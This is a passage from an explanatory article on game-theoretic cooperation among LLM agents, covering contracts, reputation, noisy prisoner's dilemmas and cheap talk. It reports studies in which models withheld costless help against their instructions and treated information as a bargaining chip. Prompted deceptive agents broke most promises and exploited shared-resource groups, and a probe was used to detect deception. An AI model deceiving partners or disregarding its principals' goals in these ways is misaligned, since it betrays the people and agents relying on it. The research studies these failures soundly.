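More importantly, the mechanisms differ in what an agent has to believe about the others. Under repetition, an agent benefits from cooperating only if its partner will reciprocate, whereas a good contract makes cooperation worthwhile whatever the partner does. One competent agent can also write the contract for everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case, and in the public goods game 94% did. Mediation is a little more demanding because agents have to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to do so even after the group had chosen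 a workable plan.

Reputation requires the most reasoning from an agent, which must read a stranger's record, guess what it implies, and predict how later strangers will read its own. Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what the rules change and use that to make a good decision. Under reputation, 58% of the agents' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what others intended, far more than under any other mechanism. The fuller record also did worse than the simple one, although the proof depends on the extra information.

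The agents weren't using reputation in the way the theory describes. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler record, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.32, even though a longer expected future should strengthen the incentive to protect one's record. Under repetition, the same change made little difference, which fits the theory better because 70% and 90% are both above the threshold.

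This ranking applies to particular versions of the mechanisms. Tewolde points out that the agents had no way to agree on a shared rule for judging records, and that the voting procedures may have helped mediation and contracts. Contracts also need more outside support, because someone has to check which pallet was fresh and make the hospitals pay.

### Similar agents and readable programs

Two other mechanisms could support cooperation even in a game played only once. In one, each agent submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. Two copies of the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect" are in equilibrium, because an agent that switches to a different program meets defection. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea, called *program equilibrium*, in 2004. It suits classical agents, whose code is their decision rule. Reading the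 short script that calls a language model would reveal much less about what the model will do.

In the other mechanism, agents learn how similar they are. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice with probability s. A then expects a payoff of 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) from defecting, so cooperating looks better when s exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This argument uses evidential decision theory, which treats A's own choice as evidence about B's. Critics reply that A's choice doesn't cause B's, and that A would do better by defecting whatever B has chosen.

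Tewolde reports that LLM agents generally cooperated more when the prompt gave a higher similarity score, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison of the models' choices or was arbitrary. The agents also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. Because even arbitrary scores affect cooperation, an agent could easily abuse the mechanism by falsely claiming to be similar.

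### Withholding help that costs nothing

In the dilemmas so far, an agent could gain by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, but every agent was instructed in its prompt to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

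The best policy is to ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that followed it completed 204 tasks on average. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, an agent that still did badly was presumably failing to share. When the system answered all the requests, the agent only had to ask and submit, so a low score suggested a lack of skill. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204, averaged over five runs.

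| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but was poor at asking. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when others' help was automatic but very badly when it had to give help. Consistent with this, 39% of its recorded thoughts contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

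Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is weak. When nothing was automated, it answered 95% of requests and almost never mentioned withholding in its thoughts. Its score fell sharply only when the system sent requests on its behalf. The extra messages may have interfered with its work.

This is consistent with the folk theorem. An agent that cares only about its own revenue earns the same in the current round whether it sends or withholds, so theory gives it no reason to prefer either. Over many rounds, withholding until the other side gives something in return can be a sensible way to trade. But the agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue, and sharing is plainly better for that goal. The assumption that they would adopt the instruction as their own goal was wrong.

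Adding a bonus for senders, worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. The bonus improved GPT-5-mini's output by 75%, but a prompt that spelled out the best policy improved it by 99%. All eight models date from 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models, but the method for telling the two failures apart will probably stay useful for longer.

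### Contributing when it gains nothing

Newer models can show the opposite fault. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, or 20 per player, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. When that probability is zero, contributing only wastes units, for both the player and the group.

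Four of the five models still contributed when the risk was zero. In ten games per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 units on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. The high-risk games alone would have made most of these models look like skilled cooperators.

But the first prompt never stated the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, though Grok still gave 36.7. Much of the apparent indifference to incentives therefore arose because the first prompt hadn't told the agents to pursue the payoff.

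Stating the goal didn't fully solve the problem, because Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each at 10% risk. Below a 50% risk, a player who cares only about average earnings does better to contribute nothing and accept the gamble. Strong dislike of risk could explain these contributions, but not why Qwen and Grok, under the original prompt, kept contributing after the target was safe. Those two may have added up the contributions wrongly, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

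Huynh and colleagues also found that selection can work against cooperation. Within one group, whoever contributes least always earns most, as long as the players stand to keep anything. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection by payoff favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor relative to its partners. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 with random mixing, selection favoured Gemini, which paid its fair share, at moderate and high risk. So whether copying the top earners spreads cooperation depends on the game and on how the agents meet.

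### Longer records and less cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found that agents often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, even though reciprocity needs memory. Seven open models played versions of the four games in *CoopEval*, each against copies of itself. The prompts stated a 99% chance of another round and asked the models to maximize their long-run payoff. The first four columns give the percentage of cooperative choices in the trust game, by the number of past rounds the models could see. The last column gives the prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

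| Model | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 51 | 32 | 10 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 29 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2 | 45 | 21 | 2 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 38 | 39 | 35 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 51 | 33 | 7 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 93 | 58 | 7 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 100 |

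The zero-round column matches theory, because an agent that can't see past behavior can't reward or punish it. When agents could see more than two past rounds, cooperation in the trust game collapsed for five of the seven models. The effect is less general than the paper's title suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined only for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B, and the 18 of 28 combinations that Liu and colleagues count as "cursed" include Mistral-7B's three-point drop in the trust game.

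The content of the record mattered more than its length. When researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. They also paired an agent given two rounds of history with one given 80. For Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the agent with the longer record cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner.

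Written reasoning often made the decline worse. When it could see 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of trust-game choices if it reasoned first and in 100% if it answered directly. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long run, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games. They take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned only to cooperate. In games against its own copies, an agent that always cooperates would score just as well.

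These results are also consistent with the folk theorem. The payoffs and the chance of another round were the same at every history length, and an agent that sees eighty rounds can ignore all but the last two, so cooperation was still a possible equilibrium. The theorem also allows for the collapse, because an agent that cooperates only until the first defection, and sees the complete record, would defect forever after a single bad round. But the results contradict the prediction that agents will cooperate if they have good reason to. What a builder puts in the prompt is therefore part of the incentive design. The same two hospitals, with the same contract terms and the same prospect of future trade, might trade well or badly depending on how many past deliveries their agents can see.

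## Does cooperation survive mistaken moves?

Some of the bad deliveries in a hospital's records may be action errors, which the partner can't tell from cheating. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers worked out which strategies keep cooperation going despite such errors.

Tit-for-tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, copes badly with mistaken moves. In what follows, C means fresh stock, D means old stock, and A's move comes first. Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and have settled into CC. One Monday B's warehouse loads old stock by mistake, so the outcome is CD. The next Monday A copies B's D while B copies A's C, which gives DC, and the Monday after that gives CD again. The hospitals keep taking turns punishing each other until another mistake happens.

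The effect of that second accident depends on whose it is. Suppose A is due to ship old stock and B fresh. If A's warehouse loads fresh stock by mistake, the outcome is CC and the feud is over. If B's warehouse loads old stock by mistake, the outcome is DD, and both keep defecting. Let ε be the chance that any one move goes wrong, and assume it is small enough to ignore two accidents on the same Monday. Each Monday, the chances of a change are then:

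- from CC to alternating punishment, 2ε, because either warehouse can slip;
- from alternating punishment to CC, ε;
- from alternating punishment to DD, ε;
- from DD to alternating punishment, 2ε.

In the long run the pair must enter each condition as often as it leaves it, so it spends a quarter of all Mondays in CC, a quarter in DD, and half in alternating punishment, split evenly between CD and DC. Each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation. Both would average the same 2.25 if they chose by tossing a coin.

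Two tit-for-tat players get the same long-run average payoff whether mistakes happen once in a thousand moves or once in ten, because rarer mistakes start fewer feuds but also take longer to end them. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) found a similar effect in populations whose members copy successful neighbours. If the available strategies respond deterministically and only to the partner's last move, any error rate above zero removes the advantage that endless repetition gives to cooperation.

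Long-run effects can take a long time to appear, though. If two hospitals trade weekly and each make a mistake 1% of the time, the first mistake would come after about a year on average.

Tit-for-tat also loses its lead in a mixed field. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original code of all 63 entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Without errors, tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. When they reversed 1% of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and at least ten entries overtook tit-for-tat. One of them, by Otto Borufsen, had routines for escaping alternating and mutual defection. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have added some forgiveness if Axelrod's rules had included errors.

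### Three repairs

A *generous* version of tit-for-tat cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. If g is too high, the partner gains by defecting, so we need to know how high g can be before that happens.

Suppose A is generous, and B considers cheating once and then going back to fresh stock. B gains 5 − 3 = 2 that Monday. On the next, A punishes with probability 1 − g, which costs B 3 − 0 = 3. By then B has cooperated again, so A does too. Cheating doesn't pay if

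2 ≤ 3 × (1 − g), which rearranges to g ≤ 1/3.

If B instead cheated every Monday, it would average 5g + 1 × (1 − g) = 1 + 4g. This is at most 3 when g is at most 1/2, so the stricter limit of 1/3 applies. That limit assumes that the trade is almost certain to continue. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity can repair tit-for-tat without exposing an agent to exploitation.

*Contrite* tit-for-tat lets an agent recover from its own mistakes. If the agent defects by accident, it accepts the partner's punishment and does not retaliate. This recovery does not depend on chance, but the agent has to know that its move was a mistake.

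An agent using *win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1, regardless of who wronged whom. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that this rule did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection.

Here is the same accident under each rule, when both agents follow it. The asterisk marks the mistaken pallet.

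| Rule | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | CC | CD* | DC | CD | DC |
| Generous | CC | CC | CD* | DC | CC | CC |
| Contrite | CC | CC | CD* | DC | CC | CC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | CC | CD* | DD | CC | CC |

The generous row shows one possible course, in which A punishes in week 4 and B forgives by chance in week 5. With g at 1/3, the quarrel lasts three weeks on average, counting the week of the accident. Between contrite agents, the quarrel lasts two weeks unless something else goes wrong. Under win-stay, lose-shift, A gets 0 in week 3 and switches to D, while B gets 5 and stays with D. Both then earn 1 and switch back to C.

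The same method as for tit-for-tat gives each rule's long-run averages. The last two columns show results against a partner that always defects, with no errors.

| Rule | With its own copy, 1% errors | With its own copy, 10% errors | Against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
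| Contrite | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

For comparison, two agents that always try to cooperate would average 2.89 with 10% errors, so the contrite rule loses very little.

A constant defector can exploit win-stay, lose-shift. The strategy cooperates and scores 0, switches to defection and scores 1, then cooperates again. The defector alternately scores 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, constant defection scores slightly higher on average than cooperation whenever the game might end.

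Wu and Axelrod compared the three repairs in tournaments, simulated populations and theory, and judged Pavlov "not robust". Generous tit-for-tat did very well among players that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat did even better among players that had. The other players matter because contrition works only if the agent that made the mistake is contrite. When a plain tit-for-tat partner makes a mistake, a contrite agent punishes it, the partner retaliates, and the feud continues. A generous agent can end a feud that either side started.

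Contrition also fails when one agent misreads the other's action. If B's scanner logs A's fresh stock as old, B punishes A, A thinks it has done nothing wrong, and each believes the other wronged it.

### Strategies that language models write as programs

A language model can write a complete strategy in advance for a computer to play. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies in ordinary language, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). ChatGPT-4o then turned all of them into Python programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, and in the noisy version every move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

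Once the model has written such a program, the program is a classical agent, so the older predictions should fit it, and they mostly do. The cooperative and neutral programs tended to open with C and then play something close to tit-for-tat. With a direct prompt, Claude's cooperative programs averaged 2.99 against one another without errors and 2.07 with errors, which is below tit-for-tat's 2.25. ChatGPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62, about level with win-stay, lose-shift.

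The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When it described the dilemma as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, Claude's cooperative programs lost much less, falling from 2.64 to 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic case made it easier for the model to allow for accidents.

They then simulated competition between the attitudes with a *Moran process*, a standard model of selection in small populations. It starts with 12 players, each with one attitude. Every player meets every other, using a program drawn at random from the 25 for its attitude. The simulation picks one player to copy, with higher earners more likely to be picked, and the copy replaces a player chosen purely at random. These steps repeat until all 12 players share an attitude. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its share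 of the starting population.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four later models and 500 runs per setting instead of 100. The table below, which also includes the two original models, shows the percentage of runs that aggressive players won, first without errors and then with them, when each population began with four players of each attitude. Chance would give 33%. Besides the direct and story prompts, a third prompt asked the model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy.

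| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt | Self-revision prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 24 | 5 → 28 | 23 → 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 20 | 24 → 40 | 21 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 → 31 | 19 → 36 | 27 → 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 → 14 | 12 → 31 | 4 → 25 |
| ChatGPT-4o (100 runs) | 14 → 16 | 13 → 23 | 19 → 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (100 runs) | 4 → 15 | 14 → 17 | 16 → 37 |

Errors helped aggressive players in every case. The later models were not simply unprepared, because they wrote separate strategies for the noisy game.

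Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression. When moves can go wrong, a partner that defects after a long run of cooperation may have done so by mistake, whereas without errors it must be trying to exploit you. The case for retaliating is therefore weaker, and an aggressive player can get away with an occasional deliberate defection.

That may be part of the explanation, but the payoffs suggest a simpler one. With the direct prompt, errors lowered the payoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative programs against one another by nearly a point a round, while its aggressive programs' payoff against cooperative ones barely rose, from 1.42 to 1.45. As the gap between the attitudes narrows, luck decides more of the runs, and aggressive players' success rate approaches the 33% expected by chance. Even with errors, they clearly exceeded that figure in only a few settings.

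The same is true of populations that begin with eight aggressive players out of 12, where chance alone would give an aggressive share of 67%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the direct prompt, errors raised that share from 12% to 60%. Across the four later models, the aggressive share ended between 52% and 77%. A population of 12 is also very small. Willis, Zhao and Leibo (2026) used three models and a different rule for copying success, and found that larger groups settled into selfish play with low payoffs.

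Zúñiga Bolívar also tested whether newer models write strategies that are less affected by errors, measuring how much errors reduced the share of runs that cooperative players won. Averaged over the three prompts, the drop was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure comes from the earlier study, which had only 100 runs per setting, and the difference is well within sampling error (p ≈ 0.4). Zúñiga Bolívar calls the improvement suggestive and did not rerun the older model, arguing that adding one experiment to rescue one hypothesis would bias the result.

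The result is weaker than that, because its direction depends on the measure. Neutral and cooperative programs behaved almost identically, so which of them wins a run is largely luck. Errors added an average of 17 points to aggressive wins for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer model looks less robust by that measure. Even on the original measure, GPT-5.4 Mini dropped 15 points, compared with 6 for ChatGPT-4o. The studies also differed in method, since Zúñiga Bolívar had each model turn its own strategies into code. Each model wrote only one set of strategies per prompt, and another set might have behaved differently.

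### Direct play, with and without messages

Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested agents that choose each move as they go. Copies of Gemma-3-12B played each other for 30 rounds, with one move in ten reversed. Games were either silent or open, meaning that each agent could write its partner one sentence per round after choosing its own move. The prompt gave each agent one of three personas. A neutral agent had no special instructions. A benevolent agent cared about its partner's payoff as much as its own and didn't wish to deceive, but would defend its score. A deceptive agent put its own payoff first and could consider misleading its partner. Every pairing of personas played 15 games in each condition.

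One silent game between two neutral agents went much as the theory of tit-for-tat predicts. They cooperated until round 6, when one defected on purpose to test the other. They then copied each other's moves out of step, one returning to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

Misjudging the partner can keep such a feud going. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model played 50 games of 30 rounds against a tit-for-tat program, without any random errors. As mutual defections piled up, the model increasingly took its partner for one that always defects, and so kept defecting. The mistake is partly understandable, because the model could see only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of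 mutual defection the two strategies look identical. But in 94.6% of the rounds in which it misidentified tit-for-tat, the model had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning before changing its answer.

Messages helped the neutral Gemma agents recover. After a round of mutual defection, their chance of returning to cooperation rose from 0.09 in silence to 0.22 with messages, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.05–0.14 and 0.18–0.27) don't overlap. In one open game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and in round 18 both did.

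To describe these habits, the researchers checked which known strategies best predicted each agent's choices. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh variants of tit-for-tat, such as one that defects twice each time its partner defects, but with messages they resembled forgiving variants.

The agents recovered better, but their scores were still modest. Two neutral agents averaged 2.33 points a round in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' payoff table. With the same error rate, two tit-for-tat programs that started by cooperating would average about 2.37 over 30 rounds, and two generous tit-for-tat programs about 2.75. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them.

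Too little forgiveness does not explain this. The prompt stated only a 70% chance of another round, so the game may end before A can punish B for defecting. The condition for generosity therefore becomes 2 ≤ 0.7 × 3 × (1 − g), and the maximum share of defections that A can safely forgive falls from 33% to about 5%. By that standard, neutral agents were already forgiving enough in silence.

Agents with the benevolent persona never broke a promise to cooperate, while neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises and deceptive agents broke 84%. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds where they defected and 75% of the rounds where they cooperated, so their partners could learn almost nothing from the promises.

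In the prisoner's dilemma, lying on this scale didn't help an agent for long, because its partner could defect in return. The researchers put the average payoffs into a population model in which types that earn more than average become more common. They recalculated the model 2,000 times from resampled games. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents could resist newcomers of the other types in 26% of the recalculations. With messages, the deceptive type died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70%.

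### When talk helps the deceiver

The result reversed when the same personas shared a resource. In each round of this public goods game, four agents each chose either to harvest apples or to clean up waste. The harvesters split the apples, and the cleaners got nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so it took two cleaners to keep the waste level steady. Once waste passed a threshold, the apple supply began to shrink, eventually to zero.

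The table shows average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

| Group | Deceptive agent, silent | Deceptive agent, with messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent told the group that it was cleaning or would clean. The other agents cleaned more often when messages were possible (71–78% of the time, compared with 62–63% without messages), and the deceptive agent took most of the extra apples.

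The prompts listed what every agent had done in earlier rounds, so the others could have compared the deceptive agent's words with its record. But the deceptive agent may not have needed the others to believe it. If one member never cleans, the other three must do all the cleaning or lose the apples, and they cannot keep anyone from harvesting. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with a single partner, but here punishing the deceiver meant letting the waste build up for everyone.

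Messages didn't reliably help honest groups either. When a benevolent agent joined three neutral ones, the group's total fell from 9.38 to 8.38, because the agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs of deceit inside the model. They took the 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent promised to cooperate but its final move was to defect. The agent had chosen to defect in all but 25 of these rounds, where it had chosen to cooperate and the program had reversed its move. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to tell the two groups apart. It scored a perfect 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used the messages scored 0.65, and one that used the agent's written reasoning scored 0.50.

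The probe's perfect accuracy may not show that it detected an intention to deceive. The probe read the activations at the point where the model was stating its move, and the two groups differ in which move that was, so it may have detected only that the model was about to output "Defect". An operator who wants to tell accidents from betrayals could instead log each chosen move before carrying it out, as the researchers' program did.

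All these results come from one small model. The deceptive agents' prompts permitted them to deceive, so the 84% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent without such a prompt would lie. What the agents did when they played without communicating fits the classic prediction that feuds follow a defection. But the researchers did not tell any agent to follow one of the classic remedies, so these results don't show whether the remedies work for LLM agents in direct play.

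### What an apology adds

Classic strategies could communicate only through their moves. An LLM agent can also write, "We meant to send fresh stock, but the warehouse loaded the wrong pallet." If the partner believes this explanation, the two hospitals can avoid a cycle of retaliation.

The Gemma experiment didn't really test apologies of this kind. The history showed only the moves as executed, so an honest agent couldn't know that it had something to apologise for, and it couldn't have played contrite tit-for-tat either. The messages seem to have helped because two agents stuck in alternating punishment have to return to cooperation in the same round, and announcing their next moves lets them do that. For apologies to work, a builder would have to give the agent a record of the moves it chose as well as the moves that were executed.

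A deceiver can send the same apology. If A forgives every defection that comes with an apology, then g is 1 for any partner that apologises, and B can cheat every Monday, blame the warehouse, and earn 5 each time. Apologising carries no penalty, so every cheat would do it. Against such a partner, the limit on generosity is the same as if B had said nothing, and A can safely forgive no more than a third of apologies. The theory of cheap talk addresses whether honest agents can make such penalty-free messages believable.

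The record of past deliveries gives A some protection. With a 10% error rate, a partner that always means to cooperate will have about three accidents in 30 rounds, and will have seven or more in only one game out of 40. A can reasonably stop accepting excuses somewhere between three and seven. To set that limit, A needs to know the error rate, but the Gemma agents knew only that players could "occasionally" take an unintended action. A careful deceiver can also cheat a few times and stay within the normal range, which is the kind of restrained aggression Willis and colleagues had in mind.

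B can also back up the apology by accepting a loss, as contrite tit-for-tat does. If B ships fresh stock the next Monday and accepts old stock in return, it gives up 3 points. A deliberate cheat gains only 2, so nobody can profit by cheating and then apologising this way.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes how an LLM agent responded to a costly apology. Two Gemini agents acted as producers who both earn more if both limit their output, and they had settled on 3.75 units each. The researchers then forced one agent's output up to 5.625, and the other retaliated by producing 5. When the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5, well below its fair share, the other immediately returned to 3.75. They call this a successful apology, although the agents exchanged no messages. The researchers ran the test only once and imposed both the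 increase and the cut themselves, so it shows that an LLM agent can accept a costly apology, but not that one would offer it unprompted.

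## Do agents tell the truth when their interests differ?

An agent gives up nothing by sending an apology or a promise, so its partner has to consider whether it would gain by sending a false one. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, agents whose prompts permitted deception broke most of their promises. But interests often differ only a little, and then a partner can believe part of what it hears. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much.

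Suppose hospital A runs short of gloves and asks B for boxes from its surplus. A's agent knows how many boxes A needs. B's agent knows only that the number lies between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. B wants to send exactly what A needs, while A wants 12 boxes more as a reserve. In the model, the need is the *state* ω, a number between 0 and 1. B's shipment is the action a, and the bias b is A's wish for extra, here 0.12. The payoffs are

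B: −(a − ω)²  and  A: −(a − ω − b)²,

so each hospital loses more the further the shipment is from its own ideal.

A can't credibly state the exact number. If B believed A's number, A would ask for 12 boxes too many. If B expected that and subtracted 12, A would gain by adding 24, and so on. A vaguer message can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the true value.

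Suppose A says either "a little" or "a lot", with the dividing line at t, and B responds to each message by sending the average need it implies. B then sends t/2 or (1 + t)/2. At the dividing line, A must find the two shipments equally good, or it would gain by using the other message for needs close to the line. A's ideal there, t + b, therefore lies halfway between the two shipments:

t + b = t/2 + 1/4, which rearranges to t = 1/2 − 2b.

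With b = 0.12, the line is at 0.26, and the two intervals have lengths 0.26 and 0.74. B sends either 13 boxes or 63. If A needs 20 boxes, it would like B to send 32. Thirteen is 19 too few and 63 is 31 too many, so A does best to say "a little", which is true.

With more intervals, each is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N of them, the lowest has length (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which must be above zero. The largest possible N is

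−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

For b = 0.12 this is 1.6, which rounds up to 2. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so A can convey nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof but confirmed that intervals of this kind form an equilibrium.

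The formula gives an upper limit, because there is always an uninformative equilibrium too, called *babbling*. In it, A's messages are unrelated to its need, and B ignores them and sends 50 boxes every time. Neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

B's average loss is 0 if it learns the exact number, 0.035 with two intervals, and 0.083 with babbling. A's average loss is higher by b², or 0.014, in each case. Both hospitals would therefore do better if B could rely on exact reports, but A's temptation to exaggerate prevents this.

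### Models state the number and add the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders. Four were older models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B), and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). They told each model the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked it for one short message. They used a neutral prompt, one with an instruction to maximise the model's payoff, and one with an emphasis on accuracy and honesty. They gave each model 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt, and logged 39,569 calls in total.

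The table shows how much the messages revealed about the state, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the receiver can tell which twentieth of the range contains the state). It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in theory | Information measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
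| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But they revealed far more than should be possible under the theory, because the models added the bias to the true number and sent the result instead of naming an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias.

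The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four older models almost never did. To see whether the reasoning models had calculated the intervals, the researchers also gave them an impossible number, two higher than the true one. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and named a true equilibrium interval in 9–35% of messages, while the others did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 often used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been filling in a familiar formula.

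An error in the analysis software initially hid these results. The program took the first number in each message and fitted a single line relating those numbers to the states. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, so it treated interval labels and state values as if they were on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named a correct interval in 80% of its messages, but the program found only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. After the correction, it found six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. The researchers also added a check that searches the text directly for the correct intervals, without any fitting. Another decoder, which compared messages by general meaning, made even the plain numbers look almost uninformative. Conclusions about whether a model tells the truth can therefore depend on the software used to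 read its messages.

### Honesty or a simple strategy?

The study's title calls the models "truthful", and a receiver who knows that they always report a number 0.12 too high can recover the state. But the number itself is not literally true, and it is the best message to send to a receiver who believes it, because that receiver will then do exactly what the sender wants. The sender's average loss against three kinds of receiver can be calculated from the payoffs for b = 0.12.

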